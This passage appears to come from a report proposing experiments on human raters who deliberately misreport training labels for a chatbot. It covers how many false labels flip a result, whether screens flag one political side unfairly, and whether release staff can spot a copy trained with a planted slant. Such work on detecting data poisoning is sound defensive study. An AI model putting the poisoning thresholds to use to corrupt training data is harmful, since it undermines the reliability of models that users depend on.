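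The team should also record how many labels each misreporter submitted before someone flagged her. If misreporters usually submitted 300 labels before being flagged, on a topic where 167 are enough to reverse the result, the checks would be too slow to protect the model. The team should report results separately for the two political sides, because a screen built around the researchers' own judgments might flag one side far more often than the other.

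People paid to lie may behave differently from people who believe in a cause, and they risk nothing if caught. The trial also would not show how many real misreporters there are. But it would replace the invented 90% and 50% in the base-rate example with measured figures, and the company could then work out how many honest raters it would wrongly accuse for each misreporter it found.

The same method would work for the tests of political bias. The team could train one copy of the chatbot with a known slant on a single topic, mix it with several honestly trained copies, and ask the staff who approve releases to pick it out.
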